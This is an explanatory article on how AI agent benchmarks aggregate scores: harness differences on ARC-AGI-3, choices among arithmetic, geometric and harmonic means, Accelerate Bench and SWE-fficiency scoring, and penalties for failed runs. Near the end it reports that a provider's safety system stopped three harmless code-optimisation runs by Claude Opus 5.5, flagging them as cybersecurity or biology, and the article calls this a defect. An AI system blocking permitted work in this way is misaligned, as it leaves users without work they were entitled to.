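Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

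The amount of reasoning affected scores far more on the Standard harness than on the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on its low setting and 62.7% on its highest. On the Provider Adapter, all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even the one with no extra reasoning. Perhaps the model needs a lot of reasoning to reconstruct a game from its notes at every move, but much less if it can build on what it has already worked out.

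More elaborate harnesses can raise the scores of older models as well. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games in this harness. However, Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, while each person in the foundation's study had only one attempt.

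ARC Prize excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard because developers can study those games in advance. To demonstrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. A specialised harness may also help on one game but not another. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35.

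The yearly contest avoids part of this problem by using private games and limiting the hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using an open model and nine hours on one graphics processor. Its agents keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the hypotheses they have ruled out, and consult them as they play. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the contest with a score of 72.56%. The same team had won the 2025 trial contest with 12.58%, on an earlier version of the score and only three games.

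### When agents pass the human baseline

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because it thought even an agent that could solve a game would need many more actions than a person. But on its highest setting with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The score reflects almost none of this advantage. An agent that takes half the human's actions has a squared ratio of 4, which the level cap reduces to 1.15. If the agent does equally well on the other levels, the limit on the game score then removes the 0.15 above 1. Astra could halve its actions again without raising its score. ARC Prize had to use the action counts for individual levels to show how far ahead of people Astra was.

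The total is capped at 100%, and leading models have reached that cap on the Provider Adapter, so the benchmark can no longer rank them there, even if they differ in efficiency. It can still rank them on the Standard harness.

ARC Prize also found a "binary-like" pattern in leading models' results. Once a model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. SARBLOH's results are broadly similar. In one run on the public games, it completed 143 of the 183 levels. On those levels, it took a median of 0.77 times as many actions as the human, and it earned the maximum score of 115% on 62% of them. Its total was 59.4%, mainly because it earned nothing on the 40 levels it didn't complete and late levels have the largest weights.

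If this pattern holds, squaring the ratio matters much less than the dispute about it suggests, because the level weights and the number of completed levels determine nearly all of the score. An agent that matches the human on four of five levels and fails the last scores 66.7% whether the ratio is squared or linear. Squaring matters mainly for agents that finish levels slowly, as brute-force programs still do. The entry that won the 2025 trial contest used 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels.

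The rule that stops agents at five times the human count may exaggerate the pattern, because it turns the slowest successes into failures. But it doesn't affect successes at two to four times the human count, and those would be common if models usually understood a game but played it badly.

Astra was efficient in actions but expensive to run. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at $12.78, based on a $115 fee for a session of about nine games. People also receive $5 for each game they solve. Without that bonus, Astra cost about 27 times as much per attempt. But people fail more often. At the 42% success rate from the public games, each game solved by a person costs about $35, including the bonus, which lowers the ratio to about 10. The semi-private games are harder, so the true ratio is probably lower.

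More reasoning lowered the cost in most cases. On the Standard harness, the highest setting cost $26,098 and the setting with no extra reasoning cost $49,791, perhaps because a model that thinks more before each move needs fewer moves. ARC Prize also makes a comparison far less favourable to AI, counting only the cost of electricity equivalent to the energy a person's brain uses, about 0.067 cents per game. But a model's price covers hardware, staff and profit as well as electricity, so it is fairer to compare it with the payments to participants.

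## Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

ARC-AGI-3's total is the arithmetic mean of its game scores, which is the ordinary average. Some benchmarks that measure speedups use the geometric or harmonic mean instead, and the choice can reverse a ranking. For n positive scores x₁ to xₙ, the three means are

- arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n
- geometric mean = (x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ)^(1/n)
- harmonic mean = n/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ).

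The scores 1 and 4 have an arithmetic mean of 2.5, a geometric mean of 2 and a harmonic mean of 1.6. Unless all the scores are equal, the arithmetic mean is the highest of the three and the harmonic mean the lowest.

All three belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p)/n)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Increasing p gives high scores more influence relative to low ones. M_p approaches the highest score as p goes to infinity and the lowest as p goes to negative infinity.

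Choosing a mean is much like choosing a penalty curve to apply to each score before averaging. Squaring every score and taking the arithmetic mean ranks agents in the same order as the power mean with p = 2, because the power mean only adds a square root, which doesn't change the order. Averaging the logarithms of the scores ranks agents in the same order as the geometric mean.

### Which improvements count equally

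Under the arithmetic mean, adding 0.1 to a score has the same effect on the result whichever score it is. Under the geometric mean, the same is true of raising a score by 10%. Under the harmonic mean, it is true of cutting a score's reciprocal by a fixed amount. If the scores are speedups, each reciprocal is the new running time as a fraction of the old one. Cutting one program's time from 100% to 90% of the original therefore counts as much as cutting another's from 20% to 10%, although the first change raises the speedup from 1 to 1.11 and the second raises it from 5 to 10.

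The means also differ in how much they reward one very large success. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) illustrates this with two programs. If an agent makes one program ten times as fast and leaves the other unchanged, its arithmetic mean speedup is 5.5, its geometric mean is 3.2 and its harmonic mean is 1.8.

The harmonic mean limits how much one high score can raise the overall result. If ten tasks have equal scores, raising one without limit increases the harmonic mean by at most 11%. The arithmetic mean limits how much one low score can reduce the result, since cutting one of the ten to zero lowers it by only 10%. The geometric mean has neither limit, so one failed task gave agent B a geometric mean of zero in the four-task example.

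### Averaging ratios or dividing totals

The average speedup over several programs can differ greatly from the speedup of the whole workload. In *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, John gives three workloads in which five programs have the same speedups but different running times. The table shows each program's old and new running times in seconds.

| Program | Speedup | Workload 1 | Workload 2 | Workload 3 |
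|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 500 → 250 | 200 → 100 | 100 → 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 → 50 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 200 → 50 | 400 → 100 | 100 → 25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1,000 → 1,250 | 80 → 100 | 100 → 125 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 250 → 200 | 125 → 100 | 100 → 80 |
| Total | | 2,000 → 1,800 | 905 → 500 | 500 → 380 |
| Old total / new total | | 1.11 | 1.81 | 1.32 |

The first workload gains little because its longest program became slower. In general, if Bᵢ is a program's old time, Tᵢ its new time and sᵢ its speedup, then

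ratio of totals = 1/(w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ), with wᵢ = Bᵢ/(B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ).

This ratio is a harmonic mean of the speedups, weighted by each program's share of the old total time. It is also an arithmetic mean of the speedups, weighted by each program's share of the new total time. If all programs take equally long on the old system, as in workload 3, the plain harmonic mean gives the right answer, 1.32. If they take equally long on the new system, as in workload 2, the plain arithmetic mean gives the right answer, 1.81. Both conditions can hold only if every program speeds up by the same factor.

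The geometric mean of the five speedups is 1.52, which does not match the speedup on any of the workloads. John argues that the geometric mean suits quantities that multiply, such as the gains of successive amplifier stages, but not running times, which add up.

The same distinction applies to efficiency ratios. Suppose a person needs 10 minutes for one task and 100 for another, while an agent needs 5 and 200. The ratios of the person's time to the agent's are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the agent appears 25% faster. Dividing the total times gives 110/205, or 0.54, so the agent needs almost twice as long for the two tasks together.

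### Rankings that depend on the reference machine

Computer engineers have argued about these means since the 1980s. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean for results divided by a reference machine's results, because the choice of reference machine then doesn't affect how two machines compare.

When scores are measured relative to a reference system, their arithmetic mean can favor different systems depending on which one is the reference. In one example, processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time on two programs, and processor Y takes 10 and 80. With X as the reference, Y's relative times are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower than X. With Y as the reference, X's relative times are 2 and 0.5, so X looks 25% slower than Y. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, so the processors tie.

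With the geometric mean, the choice of reference machine doesn't affect the ranking for any set of programs, because dividing every machine's times by the same reference times divides every geometric mean by the same number. No other power mean has this property. For example, if one processor takes half as long as another on one program and twice as long on a second, each processor has relative times of 0.5 and 2 when the other is the reference. If p is positive, the power mean of these times is above 1, so each processor looks slower than the other when the other is the reference. If p is negative, the mean is below 1 and each looks faster.

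In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) instead considered a computer faster if it finishes the same set of programs in less time, so a good summary should follow total time. In Smith's example, three computers run two programs of 100 million arithmetic operations each. The means in the table are of speed, in millions of operations per second.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
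|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean puts Computer 1 far ahead, although it takes 25 times as long as Computer 3. The geometric mean ties Computers 1 and 2, although Computer 1 takes nine times as long. Only the harmonic mean ranks the computers in the same order as total time. When the programs contain equal numbers of operations, the harmonic mean equals total operations divided by total time, which for Computer 2 is 200 million operations divided by 110 seconds.

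Smith accepted that the geometric mean gives the same comparison with any reference machine but called it "consistently wrong". Smith proposed adding up the times first and dividing by a reference afterwards, if at all. If program 1 has a weight of 0.6 and program 2 a weight of 0.4 in the example from Fleming and Wallace, processor Y is slower than X by weighted average time (38 to 28) but appears faster by weighted geometric mean (23.0 to 26.4).

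Total time also meets Fleming and Wallace's requirement, since it needs no reference machine. Their requirement leads to the geometric mean only if designers rescale each program's time before combining the times. Whether they should rescale depends on whether a program's length reflects its importance.

In Smith's table, the ranking by total running time depends on how long each program is. If program 2 were a thousand times shorter and its running times shrank in proportion, the totals would be 2.0, 10.1 and 20.02 seconds. The ranking would be reversed, with Computer 1 first and Computer 3 last. The geometric mean would still put Computer 3 first and tie the other two. Smith's solution is to weight the programs according to the work the computer will really do. This works well for a buyer who knows the future workload, but many benchmark designers don't know it.

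### Whose time the harmonic mean counts

Researchers still disagree about which mean to use. Eeckhout's 2024 article *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup* recommends, in its full title, replacing the geometric mean of speedups with an "equal-work (or equal-time)" harmonic mean. Nematallah objects that this assumes the programs run one after another, so that their times add up.

That assumption holds for the parts of a single program. If a part that takes half the time becomes infinitely fast, the whole program becomes only twice as fast, and the harmonic mean of the two parts' speedups gives this result. But a benchmark suite usually contains independent programs. In SPEC, a standard suite for comparing processors, one test takes 503 seconds on a particular machine and another takes 113. Nematallah points out that the first isn't 4.5 times as important, and therefore recommends the geometric mean for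 such suites because it counts a given percentage improvement equally on every program.

The objection is sound but somewhat too narrow, because total time can matter even when tasks run on different days or computers. A company that rents computers by the hour benefits equally from an hour saved on any task. The plain harmonic mean of speedups suits such a company if its programs originally took equal time. Using the geometric mean assumes that halving a running time is equally valuable whether it saves a second or a week. That may be reasonable for a general test of skill, but the geometric mean is a poor way to estimate a computing bill.

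For many comparisons, the choice of mean makes little difference. Nematallah plots the arithmetic and harmonic means of SPEC results for more than 9,000 machines and finds a strong correlation. But the two means can rank a pair of machines differently. One NEC server has a harmonic mean 19% higher than a Supermicro server's, although the Supermicro has a slightly higher arithmetic mean.

Nematallah also distinguishes this kind of summary from averaging repeated measurements. If a tester times the same program ten times to reduce random error, the best mean depends on how the errors are distributed. To compare agents across different tasks, the designer has to decide which improvements are equally valuable, and can't infer this from the distribution of the scores.

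### Large speedups and hidden slowdowns

Agents that optimise code can produce far more uneven results than ordinary computers do. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a change that makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster. The geometric mean of the speedups, 0.1 and 1,000, is 10, which suggests a great success. Their harmonic mean is 2/(10 + 0.001), or about 0.2. If both tests originally took one second, they would now take 10.001 seconds in total instead of 2.

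Shetty and colleagues found agents making changes of this kind, which could inflate a geometric mean. GSO therefore uses a harmonic mean to combine the test results within each task before applying its pass mark.

The harmonic mean can never be more than n times the lowest of n scores. With two tests, a speedup of 0.1 on one therefore limits the mean to 0.2, however fast the other becomes. The harmonic mean can still hide a slowdown, however. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerate Bench* that speedups of 0.75 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 1.50. A designer who wants to rule out slowdowns has to check each test separately.

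Slowdowns hidden by the overall speedup were uncommon in an early set of Accelerate Bench runs. Liu and colleagues had per-input timings for 175 correct programs with an overall speedup of at least 1.25. Only eight of these were slower than the original on any input. All 107 programs with an overall speedup of at least 2 were faster on every input.

### A harmonic mean over 498 tasks

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-FFICIENCY*, use the harmonic mean for the total itself, citing Smith and Eeckhout. Their benchmark has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, including NumPy and pandas. In each task, an agent gets the library's code and an example of slow use, and must make the example faster without breaking the library's existing tests. The task score is

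agent's speedup / expert's speedup,

so an agent with a speedup of 1.2 scores 0.24 if the expert's speedup was 5. This equals the running time of the expert's version divided by that of the agent's.

If the agent submits nothing, or its change fails a test, the benchmark treats the code as unchanged. The agent's speedup is then 1, and its score is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. So a correct change that slows the program down scores lower than a change that fails a test.

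No task can score less than 0.001. This floor applies only if the expert's speedup on a failed task was more than 1,000, or if a working program takes more than 1,000 times as long as the expert's.

A single task can still dominate the total. If an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks and receives the floor on one, its total is 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33. Without the floor, failing the task with the benchmark's largest expert speedup, 249,000, would reduce the total to 498/(497 + 249,000), or 0.002, while failing a task with an expert speedup of 5 would reduce it only to 0.99. How much a failure lowers the total therefore depends almost entirely on how much the expert improved the program.

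The published results show a similar effect. Among the models of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest total, 0.225, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.148. But GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of the tasks, while Opus 4.5 did so on only 43%. GPT-5.2's total means that its programs took 6.8 times as long as the expert's on average, which a few very slow programs can cause even when most are faster. One task at the floor would supply 45% of the sum of reciprocals that determines Opus 4.5's total.

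The floor probably has a large effect on the totals. An earlier version of the paper defined the score without one and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a total of 0.041, behind Qwen3 Coder Plus at 0.064. In the current version, Sonnet 4.5 leads 0.116 to 0.068, although the shares of its programs that failed, slowed down, sped up or beat the expert did not change. Something else must have changed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total fell, and adding a floor can't lower a score.

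Ma and colleagues chose a ratio rather than the percentage of tasks solved, partly to reward agents that outperform humans. The harmonic mean works against this aim unless an agent beats the experts on many tasks. An agent that matches the expert on 497 of 498 tasks and makes the remaining program infinitely fast would score only 1.002.

### Accelerate Bench

Accelerate Bench reports both a harmonic-type total and a geometric mean, and the two rank different agents first. Liu and colleagues built its 32 tasks from problems set in six supercomputing competitions, in fields from molecular simulation and ocean modelling to quantum circuits. Each task provides a working program, a workload and rules about what the agent may change. Unlike GSO and SWE-fficiency, whose tasks come from improvements that developers had already made, Accelerate Bench has no known improvement to show the agent where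 to start.

An agent has eight hours per task and can run a public test any number of times to check its program's correctness and speed. A hidden verifier then rebuilds the final program and runs it on private inputs, typically four, which are often larger than the public ones. The verifier times the whole application, so speeding up one routine helps only in proportion to that routine's share of the running time.

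If B is the original program's running time and T the new one's, a correct program scores

runtime saved = 1 − T/B, or 0 if the new program is slower,

and an incorrect program scores 0. A speedup of 2 earns 0.5, a speedup of 10 earns 0.9 and a speedup of 100 earns 0.99. The main total is the arithmetic mean over the 32 tasks. Liu and colleagues also report the geometric mean of the speedups, counting an incorrect or slower program as a speedup of 1.

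Sixteen agents each attempted every task once. The three GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex harness and the others in Claude Code. The harmonic mean in the table is calculated from the runtime saved, using a formula derived below.

| Agent | Mean runtime saved | Harmonic mean speedup | Geometric mean speedup | Tasks with speedup of 1.25 or more | Tasks with speedup of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
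| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.07 | 3.83 | 32 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 2.46 | 3.94 | 27 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 1.97 | 2.42 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 1.89 | 2.40 | 24 | 4 |
| Hy4-Preview | 45.2% | 1.82 | 2.31 | 23 | 6 |
| Hy4 | 45.0% | 1.82 | 2.41 | 24 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 1.74 | 2.47 | 22 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40.1% | 1.67 | 2.28 | 21 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 39.7% | 1.66 | 2.20 | 21 | 4 |
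| GLM-5.3-Flash | 39.3% | 1.65 | 2.20 | 22 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.9% | 1.61 | 2.19 | 20 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 1.61 | 1.92 | 24 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% | 1.52 | 1.92 | 18 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.0% | 1.52 | 1.98 | 15 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.9% | 1.51 | 2.13 | 16 | 3 |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 1.34 | 1.76 | 12 | 4 |

Of the 512 final programs, 472 were correct, so the agents differed mainly in how much faster they made the programs. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks but saved less time than Kimi K3, which was correct on 28. Most of the gains came from changes beyond the standard build and runtime settings. When Liu and colleagues changed only those settings, they saved an average of 3.85%.

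Mean runtime saved always ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean of their speedups. Let s be the speedup on a task, counted as 1 if the program is incorrect or slower. The runtime saved is then 1 − 1/s, so

mean runtime saved = 1 − mean of 1/s.

The harmonic mean is 1 divided by the mean of 1/s, which gives

harmonic mean speedup = 1/(1 − mean runtime saved).

The harmonic mean speedup rises with the average reduction in runtime. Sonnet's 67.4% reduction, for example, corresponds to a harmonic mean speedup of 1/0.326, or 3.07. If each of the 32 original programs took an hour, Sonnet's versions would take 10.4 hours in total and Opus's 13.0 hours, using the original program's runtime wherever an agent failed.

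Sonnet leads on runtime saved because it made every program at least 1.25 times as fast, while Opus did so on only 27 tasks. The provider's safety system stopped three of Opus's other five runs. Opus leads on the geometric mean because its largest speedups outweigh its weaker results. It made programs at least 10 times as fast on five tasks, compared with four for Sonnet. Under runtime saved, making an unimproved program 1.25 times as fast adds 0.2 points. If a program is already five times as fast as the original, even making it infinitely fast would add only another 0.2 points.

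If the goal is to reduce the total running time of programs of similar length, Sonnet did better in these tests. Opus's lead on the geometric mean would have disappeared if its speedup on any one task had been about 2.5 times smaller, for example 10 instead of 25.

The choice of mean also changes other agents' ranks. Kimi K3 is seventh by runtime saved but third by geometric mean, because it has more speedups of 5 or more than any agent except the two leaders. Single runs can't reliably separate agents a few points apart, so some of these rank changes may mean little.

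### Testing other scoring rules and references

Liu and colleagues tested how much the scoring rule matters, using 12 agents on an earlier version of the benchmark. They compared runtime saved with the logarithm of the speedup, which ranks agents in the same order as the geometric mean. They also tried five capped versions of the logarithm, with caps ranging from a 2× to a 32× speedup.

GPT-6 Astra came first under six of the seven rules. Under the seventh, the uncapped logarithm, Hy4-Preview came first with a geometric mean speedup of 2.13 to Astra's 2.11. The ranking was otherwise fairly stable, as all the other changes of place were between agents within two percentage points of each other on runtime saved.

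Hy4-Preview's lead on the geometric mean depends on one task, solving large systems of equations. Hy4-Preview cut the running time by 99% and Astra by 97%. These savings differ by only two percentage points, but they correspond to speedups of roughly 70 to 90 times for Hy4-Preview and 30 to 40 times for Astra. If Hy4-Preview had only matched Astra on this task, Astra would have led on the geometric mean as well.

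The rules differ mainly in how much weight they give to such large gains. The equation-solving task and a text-generation task together make up 6% of the benchmark. Across all agents, they supplied 22.1% of the points under the runtime-saved rule and 38.4% under the uncapped logarithm. With a cap at a speedup of 2, their share fell to 15.7%.

Changing the reference point had a larger effect on the harmonic mean. Liu and colleagues divided each speedup by the best speedup any of the 12 agents achieved on the same task, then recalculated the harmonic mean.

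| Agent | Geometric mean speedup | Harmonic mean speedup over the original | Harmonic mean relative to the best agent on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.11 | 1.675 | 0.790 |
| Hy4-Preview | 2.13 | 1.574 | 0.806 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.34 | 1.235 | 0.211 |
| Hy3 | 1.25 | 1.108 | 0.394 |

With the new reference, Hy4-Preview overtakes Astra, and Kimi K3 falls behind Hy3 to last place among the 12 agents. Fleming and Wallace wanted to avoid this dependence on the reference. The geometric mean would keep the agents in the same order, because changing the reference would divide every agent's overall result by the same number.

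Kimi K3's fall comes mostly from its failure on the equation-solving task, where the best speedup was 89. The benchmark counts the failure as a speedup of 1, or 1/89 of the best result. The reciprocal of that score makes up 59% of the sum used to calculate Kimi's harmonic mean. SWE-fficiency has the same weakness, because its reference is an expert whose speedups vary enormously between tasks. Accelerate Bench's main score measures speedups against the original program instead, so any one failure can lower the total by at most 1/32 of its maximum.

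## Failed runs, repeated attempts and margins of error

Accelerate Bench scores a failed run as a speedup of 1, the same as leaving the program unchanged. Designers can instead give a failure zero credit, leave the task out of the average or apply a penalty. Suppose agent J speeds up two of four programs by a factor of 4 and fails on the other two, while agent K speeds up all four by a factor of 2.25. The table shows their mean speedups.

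| Treatment of a failed run | Agent J | Agent K | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero credit | 2.00 | 2.25 | K |
| No change (a speedup of 1) | 2.50 | 2.25 | J |
| Exclusion from the average | 4.00 | 2.25 | J |
| Fine of one point | 1.50 | 2.25 | K |

Counting a failure as no change makes sense if the user can go on using the old program. Zero credit suits tasks without that fallback, such as filling in a form. A penalty is reasonable when failures waste time or do damage, and OSWorld-Human applies a form of this by lowering the score as failed runs get longer. Failed runs are best excluded only when the agent didn't cause the failure.

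### Fines in solver competitions

Competitions between problem-solving programs, or solvers, have long used fines. When a solver runs out of time, nobody knows how long it would have needed, so its mean running time is undefined. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a method for tuning such programs, deals with this by charging each unsolved problem a multiple of the time limit. The result is the penalised average runtime, or PAR:

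PAR-k = (total time on solved problems + k × T × number of unsolved problems) / number of problems,

where T is the time limit and k the multiplier. Lower scores are better. A median would avoid the undefined mean, but when the researchers tuned programs for the lowest median time, the results were less robust. Some settings ran out of time on a large minority of the problems, which a median ignores.

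The multiplier is a convention. The SAT Competition, a contest in solving logic problems, uses PAR-2 with a limit of 5,000 seconds, so an unsolved problem counts as 10,000 seconds (*Competition Tracks*). *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020) calls PAR-10 the most common measure in research on choosing the right solver for each problem.

The choice between them can decide the winner. Suppose solvers have 100 seconds for each of ten problems. Solver L solves eight in 10 seconds each, and solver M solves nine in 40 seconds each.

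| Score | Solver L | Solver M | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-1 | 28 | 46 | L |
| PAR-2 | 48 | 56 | L |
| PAR-10 | 208 | 136 | M |

M spends 280 seconds more on its solved problems than L does on its own, but it receives one fewer penalty, so it ranks higher once each penalty exceeds 280 seconds, or 2.8 times the time limit. As the penalty multiplier grows, the ranking approaches a count of solved problems, with time as the tie-break.

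The Pseudo-Boolean Competition, for problems with yes-or-no variables and numerical constraints, used that count for its main ranking until 2026, when it switched to PAR-2. In the main optimisation track of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), which had 585 problems and a one-hour limit, the solver UWrMaxSat-SCIP 2.0.4 came second with 348 solved. A hybrid solver came sixth with 354 solved, but would have come second under the old rule. The published totals imply that UWrMaxSat-SCIP spent 51,690 seconds on the problems it solved and the hybrid spent 248,715. The hybrid would overtake UWrMaxSat-SCIP if the penalty multiplier were above about 9.1 instead of 2.

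In other cases the multiplier doesn't affect the ranking. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) compares three methods on 240 problems and ranks them in the same order with multipliers of 1, 2 and 10. The order couldn't change, because the methods with better PAR-1 scores also solved more problems, and raising the multiplier only increases the penalty for unsolved ones.

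The time limit can matter more than the multiplier. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) re-scored the results of a SAT Competition. At the official limit of 5,000 seconds, the winner stayed first for every multiplier. With a multiplier of 2 and a limit below about 1,000 seconds, the fourth-place solver would have won.

Re-scoring old results can also be unfair to entrants who planned for the original rule. In a contest for counting paths in graphs, a solver called Drifters spent 100 seconds preparing for each problem. This did not hurt its official ranking, which was based on the number of problems solved, but it ranked lower under PAR-2. *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023) notes that the solver's developers would not have chosen this strategy if the contest had used PAR-2.

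### Speed on solved tasks alone

Leaving failures out of an average rewards an agent that solves only easy tasks. In the same optimisation track of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a solver called PRINTEMPS solved 10 of the 585 problems in about 2 seconds total. Local-PB, the winner, solved 369 and averaged 142 seconds on each. If only solved problems counted, PRINTEMPS would look hundreds of times as fast as the winner.

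*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses such an average. Agents try to speed up small programs from a collection of 722, and the speed score is the geometric mean of the speedups on the tasks they solve. An agent that solves one task with a speedup of 20 scores 20, but if it also doubles the speed of nine more programs, its score falls to 2.5.

Budanaz and colleagues use two safeguards to make the average usable. They report the success rate beside it, so readers can see what share of the tasks the agent solved. They also compare two set-ups, such as an agent with and without an extra tool, only on the tasks that both solve. They illustrate the method with eight invented results.

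| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup before the change | 2 | 4 | failed | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Speedup after the change | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

On the seven tasks solved both before and after the change, the geometric mean speedup rises from 2.44 to 2.97, a factor of 1.22. Averaging over all the tasks solved after the change would give 2.83, a factor of only 1.16, because the newly solved task has a below-average speedup. This unpaired comparison would therefore penalise the agent for solving an extra task. For token use, Budanaz and colleagues keep all the tasks, since an agent uses tokens even when it fails.

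The paired method works well for judging one change to one agent. It works less well for ranking many agents, because each pair of agents may share a different set of tasks.

### Runs that something else stopped

Some runs end because of a fault in the test. If a cloud computer crashes or the connection to a model fails, Liu and colleagues replace the Accelerate Bench run with a new one. They choose the replacement in advance and accept its result whatever it is, so they cannot rerun an agent until it does well. Running out of memory or time still counts as the agent's own failure. In tests of an earlier version, failed connections and cancelled jobs ended 323 runs, compared with 768 that counted towards the results.

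Testers can't always tell a technical fault from a weak model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, warn that the software around a model can fail silently and make the model look worse than it is. They also discarded the results of one customer-service agent after examining its logs and finding that test data had leaked into its instructions, which can inflate an agent's score.

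The hardest runs to score in Accelerate Bench were three that Anthropic's safety system stopped because it flagged Claude Opus 5.5's sessions as cybersecurity or biology. The tasks were to speed up programs for simplifying graphs, searching astronomical signals for pulses and simulating plasma. Liu and colleagues count the three runs as zero, which gives Opus an overall score of 59.4%. On the other 29 tasks, it scores 65.6%.

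The main argument for scoring stopped runs as zero is that a scientist using this set-up would not have received a faster program. A safety system that stops harmless work is a defect in the product. Excluding the stopped runs would also create a bad incentive, since a filter that happened to block an agent's weakest tasks would raise its average.

The argument for excluding the zeros is that they don't measure how well Opus optimises programs. Anthropic could change the filter without changing the model. The test set-up also contributed to the failures. Claude Code normally hands a flagged request to an earlier Claude model, but the researchers' connection prevented this by sending every request to Opus 5.5.

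If the three tasks are excluded, they have to be excluded for every agent. Opus's 65.6% covers 29 tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with Claude Sonnet 5.5's published 67.4%, which covers all 32. The published figures imply that Sonnet scored about 68% on the same 29. Opus stays second whether the three tasks are counted or excluded. GPT-6.1 Sol, in third place, would average only 54.3% on the 29 tasks even if it had scored zero on the other three.

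A third option is to let the handover happen and score the result. Liu and colleagues report that Artificial Analysis does this in its coding index, while Vals AI, another testing company, has published one benchmark's results both with the handover and with zeros. Substituting Sonnet's results on the three tasks would give Opus 65.2%. This is probably too high, because Sonnet was the best agent in the test and the real substitutes would be older models. A customer would learn most from a new test with the handover working. Until then, 59.4% is the right figure for the set-up as tested, and 65.6% is closer to measuring the model's skill.

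### Success once, on average or every time

Repeated runs let a tester report more than average success. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If p is the success rate on a task and the runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds on 70% of independent runs, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99.2%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.7⁴, or 24.0%. Pass@k suits work where someone can easily check the attempts and keep a good one, such as a program with reliable tests, while pass^k suits work where every failure reaches a customer. AppSci-Bench applies the same idea as pass^3 by keeping the lowest of three scores.

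The formulas for pass@4 and pass^4 apply to one task at a time. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on every task, its pass@4 is 99.2% and its pass^4 is 24.0%, which are the highest pass@4 and the lowest pass^4 possible with a 70% average. An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average, but its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 70%. Because the average success rate can't distinguish a reliable agent from an erratic one, a benchmark has to calculate both measures for each task and then average them across tasks.

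A tester with more than k runs of a task can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If seven of ten runs succeed, 35 of the 210 groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 16.7%. Raising the observed 70% success rate to the fourth power would give 24.0%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average because the fourth power is convex.

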